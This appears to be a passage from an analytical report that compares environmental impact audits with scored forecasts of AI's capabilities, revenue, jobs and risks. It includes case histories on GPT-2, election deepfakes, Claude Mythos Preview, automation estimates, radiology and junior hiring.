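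Environmental assessors can also use well-tested physical models. Before the Corps of Engineers finished the Paint Creek Dam in Ohio, it predicted that the reservoir would separate into layers in warm weather, with almost no oxygen at the bottom. Regular measurements from 1975 onwards confirmed this. Other warm reservoirs behave in the same way, and publishing a forecast doesn't change the chemistry. No equally reliable equation relates a coding model's abilities to the number of junior programmers that firms hire.

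A dam also stays in one place, so an auditor knows where to measure, can measure before construction, and can compare the river with a similar one nearby. But firms across the world can adopt a coding model within weeks, leaving few places without it for comparison. Researchers could compare occupations that use the model heavily with those that use it less, but workers move between them, so the effects spread to the comparison group.

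Accuracy rates from environmental audits probably overstate how well people can predict the social effects of AI, at least beyond the first link in the chain. The rates mostly cover familiar projects and nearby effects, and they leave out predictions that nobody could check.

Environmental assessors have also been legally required to follow up their predictions, with disappointing results. Under Canada's 1992 assessment law, follow-up programmes had to consider whether predictions were accurate and whether measures to reduce harm had worked (*Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*). But Ahammed (2007) found that monitoring in three Australian states gave assessors no real feedback for later projects (*The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*). Regulators there relied heavily on developers for information. The Australian National Audit Office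 likewise found that the federal environment department did not rigorously assess whether developers had met the conditions of their approvals.

AI developers could do better in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can record from the first day how people use it. The records will show which programming tasks firms give the model, but they won't include the graduates those firms decided not to hire.

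## AI forecasts scored at successive steps of the chain

For AI, the closest thing to an audit of impact statements is a few surveys that asked people to forecast what AI would do by a given date. Enough of those dates have passed to compare some of the forecasts with what happened. The questions range from test scores to economic growth, so they cover both early and late steps in the chain of consequences. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Cunningham (2025) puts data about AI in a similar order: what models can do, how much they raise productivity, who adopts them, what people use them for, and what then happens to hiring and wages.

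### One year ahead, from test scores to public opinion

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about AI's progress by the end of that year. Every question had the same deadline, so a longer horizon can't explain why some steps were harder to forecast than others.

The forecasters were not a representative sample of any group. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, reports that most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

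Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI models. Two others were about AI companies' annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) and public opinion. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives forecast skill compared with predicting "no change", based on the size of the error (1 is perfect).

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
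|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
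| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on the wider world. The raw errors support this, since forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. The difference between revenue and benchmarks is less clear when the forecasts are compared with a prediction of no change. By that measure, the revenue forecast had more skill than the SWE-bench forecast, which was off by seven points when the score rose only nine.

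Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100%, which means a forecast of 62% on Cybench cannot be too low by a factor of two. Revenue has no such limit, so part of the contrast comes from the units.

The forecast of public concern was very inaccurate. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. Some who went above 5% had expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public.

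Even the benchmark questions depended on both the models' ability and companies' decisions about which scores to publish. Several forecasters expected low published scores on Cybench because a high score would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks, and companies might prefer not to report it.

### A rise in risk that forecasters thought unlikely

The survey also included a question about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. These levels come between capability and harm in the chain because they describe what somebody could do with a model, whether or not anyone has done it.

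The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for a model's ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, though three questions that all resolved as "yes" are a very small test.

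Under OpenAI's rules, a model reached the high level if it could either help an expert develop a novel threat or give meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Many forecasters argued that novel threats would be hard for a model to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But meeting the second condition was enough, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

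Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which both superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much help language models could give. Neither result shows how well people can forecast an actual biological attack. An attack also requires someone to want to cause harm, obtain materials and succeed, and a forecaster could underestimate the model's help but overestimate the likelihood of every later step.

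A fourth question, about models' power to persuade people, has no answer because OpenAI removed the measure it relied on when it dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, before the deadline.

### Worse data or a longer chain

Forecasters may have done worse on the later steps because they had less data about them. Benchmarks have a history of scores, while the record of AI companies' revenue is short and patchy. Epoch AI favours this explanation and recommends collecting more data on AI's effects. If this explanation is right, the extra causal steps did not themselves make the forecasts less accurate, and better statistics would improve them.

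Old data explains only part of the miss on the revenue question. The $4.7 billion starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, faster than these forecasters expected even though they were unusually confident about AI.

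The median forecasts for benchmarks were close, so forecasters got revenue wrong because they misjudged the next link in the chain, between what models could do and what customers would pay for it. A more accurate forecast of capability would not have corrected this error, because it did not build up from errors earlier in the chain.

### Capability forecasts that fell far short

An earlier tournament suggests that AI capabilities may not be easy to forecast. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The outcomes of 38 of those questions are now known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

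On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
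| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These questions are first-order at most, since they concern only what a model can do. They looked two or three years ahead instead of one, and the participants were not mainly AI enthusiasts. Either difference could explain why the participants did so much worse than the AI Digest's forecasters.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So the participants did not generally underestimate technology, and adjusting all their forecasts to assume faster progress would not have corrected them.

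Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

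The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views about the year 2100 to trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Participants were similarly accurate, which makes a correlation hard to detect, and forecasting the price of hydrogen well may have little to do with judging extinction risk. So far, the tournament provides no evidence that better forecasters are either more or less worried about these risks.

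### Eighteen months of forecasts

More recent forecasts of capability have also been too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts (LEAP) who answer forecasting questions every month. The median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

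The writer Benjamin Todd belongs to the panel and has scored his own forecasts along with other people's. In Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the results can be arranged by step:

| Step | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Use | Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
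| Revenue | Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90bn a year by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Economy | Most forecasters: no large effect on output or employment yet | None so far |

Here the largest errors are at the start of the chain and the smallest at the end, the opposite of what the AI Digest survey suggests. The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

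Todd attributes the low benchmark forecasts partly to a mistake about the shape of progress. On the curve these scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who counts percentage points sees a two-point gain and expects another two, but the same amount of progress later adds ten. Todd had also been unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the slow trend and the fast one.

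Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI calls for some caution. He scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when a forecast of a rising quantity could already have proved too low but hardly ever too high. The record of young forecasting websites has the same bias. One of Todd's own forecasts, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may yet prove too high. But the bias doesn't affect the forecasts with 2025 deadlines, which were also too low.

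The accurate forecast about the economy isn't strong evidence of skill either. "No large effect" leaves room for many outcomes, and an economy usually resembles itself a year or two earlier. (The early evidence on particular groups of workers is more contested.)

### Growth and jobs under three scenarios

Nobody can yet score the best forecasts of AI's effects on the whole economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

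The researchers described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked for separate forecasts under each. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and a robot can help in any home or factory. The scenarios described only what AI could do, and the researchers told forecasters that law, custom or practical difficulties might delay its use.

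Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecasts of annual US economic growth for 2025–2029 under these scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting those forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5%, which is the same as the economists' overall forecast and barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. The overall forecast is close to the recent rate mainly because economists expect even very capable AI to change growth only modestly in that period.

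Economists most often attributed this to delay. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity measurably. Other economists mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

The expected effects on work are larger and come later. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. Economists expect 59.2% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 10 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues caution that it doesn't cleanly measure AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

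### Where experts disagree

This design can separate disagreement about how capable AI will be from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Either could lead two economists to expect different growth.

Karger and colleagues measured both with a variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how spread out a set of possible outcomes is. Imagine picking a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist thinks possible. If *Y* is growth, *S* the scenario and *I* the economist, the total variance splits into three terms:

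$$V[Y]=E\big[V(Y\mid S,I)\big]+E\big[V(E[Y\mid S,I]\mid S)\big]+V\big(E[Y\mid S]\big)$$

The first term is each economist's uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. The second is the disagreement between economists about average growth in the same scenario. The third is the variance that comes from differences in average growth between scenarios. The researchers split this third term into uncertainty and disagreement about which scenario will happen.

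For the economists, the shares are:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Labour-force participation, 2030 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about capability | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about capability | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

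In every column, disagreement about effects is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about capability, but both are smaller than each economist's own uncertainty. Among people who work in AI companies and AI policy, disagreement about effects is even larger for participation in 2050, accounting for 62% of the variance.

Economists disagree widely about capability. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect in the calculation that gives 0.3%, because the scenarios lead to similar growth.

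Karger and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% or 2.4%. Averaged across the two forecasters, weighted by the probability each gives to the outcome, growth is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, a gap of 5.36 points. Disagreement about capability accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for only 3%. But the contribution from capability is proportional to the square of that gap. If the gap were one point, about what the real economists expected, the same disagreement between 40% and 10% would contribute about 1/29 as much variance.

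The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because economists gave a full range of growth outcomes only overall and under rapid progress. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. This seems to matter little. Suppose half the economists gave slow progress 80% and moderate progress 10%, the other half gave the reverse, and all agreed that growth would be 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Their disagreement would account for about 2% of the variance in growth for 2025–2029, compared with the 16% in the table.

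Karger and colleagues mention a similar problem that is harder to measure. Each scenario combines many abilities, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may have different abilities in mind. Written explanations suggest that most people imagined similar AI, with its mental abilities ahead of its robotics.

### The case for disagreement about capability

Cunningham had argued the opposite, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The evidence was a set of published forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14, in which AI adds between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth.

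The extreme forecasts make different assumptions about AI. The lowest figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in effect assumed that AI would not become much more capable. The 18-point forecast by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumes that machines can do every job within 20 years. The 30-point figure comes from a model by Epoch AI that also leads to full automation, but its lead author has said he doesn't expect such growth within ten years.

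Acemoglu's calculation is itself a short chain. He estimates that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumes that each automated task saves 27% of its labour cost. After adjusting for labour's share of costs, he gets a total productivity gain of 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and, according to Cunningham, also assumed no improvement in AI. They read the evidence on each factor differently and got 0.68% a year, nearly ten times as much. The gap therefore can't come from different expectations about future AI. It also doesn't require an extreme disagreement about any one factor, because if three factors are each 2.1 times as large, their product is more than nine times as large.

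Both sides can therefore be right about the forecasts they studied. Somebody who expects 18% growth and somebody who expects almost none are probably imagining AI systems with different capabilities. Among economists who all consider the same three scenarios, most of the disagreement is about what each scenario would lead to. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the people with the most extreme views about capability, whose inclusion would make Cunningham's explanation fit better. They also suspect that showing participants charts of past growth may have kept forecasts close to it.

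The economists' result is probably more relevant to a company assessing a new model. The company can test the model, which removes much of the uncertainty about its capabilities, but according to the economists' answers, most of the uncertainty about growth and jobs would remain.

### How expectations moved in 2026

LEAP repeats some questions, so it records how people change their minds. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. On it, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

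The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people moved by less than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level. The revisions are fairly small after nine months in which AI had repeatedly exceeded the panel's forecasts.

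In one survey, AI capability nearly reached the experts' year-end forecast before the survey had closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May.

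Rising expectations about AI capability hardly affected economic forecasts. Karger and colleagues put a short version of their questions to LEAP in February 2026. The median economist there gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2025–2029. The two groups contained different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate changes of mind. Still, the matching growth forecasts are consistent with the small effect one would expect, since moving ten percentage points of probability to a scenario with one extra percentage point of growth raises the average by only 0.1 points.

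Forecasters expect some harms to depend more on the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted that Americans would report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median probability of an AI-linked catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The cybercrime forecasts will be easy to score because they use a yearly FBI total, but nobody will be able to calibrate the catastrophe forecasts in time to use them.

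Expert opinion will settle some of LEAP's long-range questions. The panel will count artificial general intelligence as having arrived when more than half its members agree that it has. A forecast of what experts will say in 2030 may differ from a forecast of what AI will be able to do. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report of one early result after critics objected to how it had presented a question about what panellists would later judge.

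### Error, disagreement and causal order

These results don't support a simple rule that error grows with each step away from the model. The worst forecast in the AI Digest survey was for public opinion, near the end of the chain, while the worst in Todd's list were for mathematics, at the start. People often underestimated test scores and revenue, which grew faster than before, but overestimated public concern, which hardly changed.

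Disagreement doesn't clearly grow with causal order either. The economists' answers allow a comparison across five outcomes. The table gives the share of the variance that comes from disagreement about effects:

| Outcome | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 16% | 19% |
| Unemployment | 15% | 25% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 14% | 19% |
| Labour-force participation | 12% | 40% |
| Median household income | 7% | 32% |

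Household income depends on growth and on who receives the gains, so it probably belongs further down the chain than growth. But in the forecasts for 2030, economists' disagreement made up a smaller share of the variance for income than for growth. In the forecasts for 2050, that share was larger for all five outcomes, and so was the total spread. These results show a consistent effect of time but not of the number of steps, although five outcomes with a debatable order are a weak test.

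Knowing how capable AI will become seems to help little in predicting its effects at the far end of the chain. Knowing whether rapid progress will happen would explain about 5% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029, 3% for labor force participation in 2030 and 0.1% for household income. One would expect this after a chain of noisy links, but the figures are also low because economists thought rapid progress unlikely. Had they given it a 50% chance, knowing whether it will happen would still explain only about 8% of the variance in growth forecasts. These figures reflect economists' beliefs, and economists may be underestimating AI's effect on growth, as other forecasters underestimated its effect on revenue.

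A forecast can also score well at the end of the chain despite a large error about AI. If growth without AI would be 2%, Acemoglu's figure implies 2.07% and Aghion and Bunel's implies 2.68%. Their estimates of AI's contribution differ tenfold, but growth varies for unrelated reasons by more than the 0.61-point gap, so it would be hard to tell from a single five-year average which estimate was better. The economists' scenarios pose the same problem. Growth of 3% up to 2030 would fall inside both the 1.2% to 5.5% range that the median economist gave for rapid progress and the 1% to 4% range for the economy as a whole.

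## AI cases in which expectations can be compared with events

The surveys in the previous section mostly scored one step of a chain at a time, whereas a case history can follow several steps in a row and show where a prediction failed. The cases here are not a fair sample, because people remember predictions that were strikingly right or wrong and forget the rest. The success rate among them is therefore weak evidence of how often such predictions succeed. Precautions may also have prevented some of the predicted harms.

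### GPT-2 and fake text

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. The company expected such tools to make fake content cheaper to produce, so the public would have to become more sceptical of text online.

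OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a small version in February 2019 and followed by larger ones in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed study of the risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI planned to release the largest version within months, but its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) allowed that a partner's findings or malicious use of the version just released could change the plan.

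OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published with the full model in November, reports tests of the early steps in the chain of consequences. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadism. The text was convincing and misuse was feasible, but although OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, it had found no strong evidence that they had done so.

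The staged release probably does not explain all of this. Other organisations had released larger language models since August, so by November anyone determined to misuse one had alternatives. But OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat, and a spammer running a downloaded model leaves no record with the model's developer.

Opinion at the time was mixed. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them.

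By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to a much stronger model, GPT-3, and could see how customers used it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) concludes that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. One common form was spam for dubious medical products, though the 2019 list had included spam in general.

The feared uses occurred later. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models, and Chinese-language accounts used to seek help with phishing and malware. In February 2026 OpenAI reported romance scams, a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, and accounts posing as law firms and American officials, according to Carrier Management (2026).

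The 2019 list named several real misuses but expected them from a model that was too weak to enable them. In November 2019, OpenAI forecast more accurately that misuse would become more likely if generated text became more reliable and coherent. None of these reports measures the last link in the chain, whether people became more sceptical of what they read or needed to.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

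More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and that January the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The expected chain of consequences was that AI would make realistic fakes cheap to produce, campaigns and foreign governments would spread them, voters would believe them, and some election results would change.

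Two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Within weeks, American regulators declared AI-generated voices in unsolicited robocalls illegal.

Later studies found fewer fakes than people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *Wired*. Half had no deceptive purpose, and some of those helped candidates campaign in other languages. Kapoor and Narayanan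 argued that the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI.

The chain seems to have failed first at the second link, because few people spread deceptive AI content on a large scale. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, this happened because an assumption about the first link was false. Fakes were already cheap to make, and an audience willing to believe them was scarce, so lowering the cost of making them changed little.

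These studies counted only content that researchers could see, so they would have missed fakes shared in private messages. None of them measured votes. The counts also come from a year when regulators, platforms and journalists were on guard against deepfakes.

In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that deepfakes would help liars dismiss real evidence, an effect they called the "liar's dividend". The effect requires only that the public know deepfakes exist. An example came in August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake.

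### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its testers had found that the model could discover and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to roughly 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's head of security testing estimated that competitors could develop similar abilities within six to eighteen months.

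The feared chain of consequences is short: a model finds flaws faster than people can, and criminals or governments use it to break into systems before anyone fixes the flaws. The restriction was meant to let defenders use the model first.

Outside reviewers partly confirmed the first link. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. This matters for defenders because they mainly need to find flaws, while attackers must also exploit them.

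The restriction on that level of ability was brief. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The forecast of harm now concerned a different product, because a criminal would also have to get round these safeguards.

One effect of Mythos since then is well documented, and the chain did not include it. In July Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher for 60 hours, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for an American digital signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery prevented harm.

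Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April. A partial test would be to list the flaws that the 40 organisations repaired and count how many of them attackers discovered independently over the following year. The head start would have given real protection if attackers found many of these flaws, and little if they found hardly any.

### Occupations at risk

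Forecasts of automation can be checked over a longer period. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required.

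In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, but this does not refute the estimate, because Frey and Osborne addressed only the first link in the chain, whether computers would be able to do the work. They left out wages, regulation and the new jobs that automation might create. Many readers assumed the later links would follow and took 47% as a forecast of job losses.

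The estimate is more open to criticism as a measure of which jobs could be computerised. Frey and Osborne gave software application developers only a 4% chance of having their work computerised, because it demanded originality. Programming became one of the first professions that AI changed substantially, so anyone who used the list in 2013 to decide which workers to watch would have overlooked programmers. Karger and colleagues note, however, that the list remains a standard baseline for classifying jobs by exposure to automation.

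### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. His remark implied a chain of consequences in which software would read scans better than doctors, hospitals would rely on it, and they would no longer need new radiologists.

Software did become good at many specific tasks, such as detecting a stroke or a lung nodule, but the expected fall in demand for radiologists did not follow. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Each product typically handles one kind of finding on one kind of scan, and it may perform worse in a hospital with different equipment. Regulators and insurers usually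 want a doctor to take responsibility. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to colleagues and patients. When reading scans gets faster, doctors order more of them.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may yet be right about the direction, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on the timing, because a radiologist takes over a decade to train. If medical schools had followed it in 2016, patients would now face a worse shortage of radiologists.

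### Junior hiring

Researchers now have data on the early links of the coding chain that this report began with, but they still disagree about what the data show. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that, after generative AI came into wide use, workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had a 13% relative decline in employment. Older workers in the same occupations were little affected.

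The 13% decline is relative to employment in other occupations, so it does not mean that 13% of the jobs disappeared. If employment fell by 6% in exposed occupations and grew by 8% elsewhere, the relative decline would be 13% (0.94 / 1.08 = 0.87).

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but as Karger and colleagues explain, it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted generative AI. This is some evidence against the coding chain, in which firms give junior tasks to a model and then hire fewer juniors. The Danish study tests the link to employers' adoption directly, whereas the American study only compares exposed occupations with others.

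The Danish result does not rule out AI as a cause either. A firm that expects next year's models to do junior work may stop hiring before it adopts any AI, just as investors sold shares in Thomson Reuters before any law firm had cancelled a subscription. Firms that have not adopted AI would then cut hiring too, and comparing them with adopters would not reveal the effect. But the same pattern would appear if AI had nothing to do with the decline. Other possible causes include technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

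Other evidence partly supports each side. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the overall mix of American occupations had stayed broadly stable. Davis (2026) found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Falling demand for workers would normally push wages down, but Karger and colleagues point out that pay could still hold steady or rise if firms were using fewer but more experienced people.

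More recently, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied (reported by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms not hiring rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. More than half of the 1.5 million is expected growth that did not happen, so the estimate depends on how long one thinks the old trend would have continued.

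A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that junior hiring would fall in occupations exposed to AI can claim success, but four years later, even with payroll records, it is still unclear whether AI caused the fall. This effect is only two links down the chain from the model, and each further link would add more competing causes.

### A scenario written in 2021

Most of these expectations covered a single subject, but in *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, tried to describe the whole course of AI for five years. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026, so each year is a link that depends on the one before it.

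*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) splits the first three years into 35 claims and grades them:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Accuracy declined along the chain of consequences, but the number of links may not be the only cause. By 2024 the scenario was two links and two years further on, and its subject had shifted from what models could do to how people would use them. The grader had the impression, from skimming the results, that technical claims had done better than societal ones. If so, the change of subject could explain much of the decline.

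The grades are also one person's judgment, made in about an hour and mostly by intuition. The grader thought one of the worst claims was that hype would fade in 2024 as growth in chatbot users slowed, but a reader thought the same claim was "completely on the money".

Kokotajlo reviewed his own scenario in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that companies would stop competing mainly on model size and would let models work longer before answering, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. If anything, he thought he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through society.

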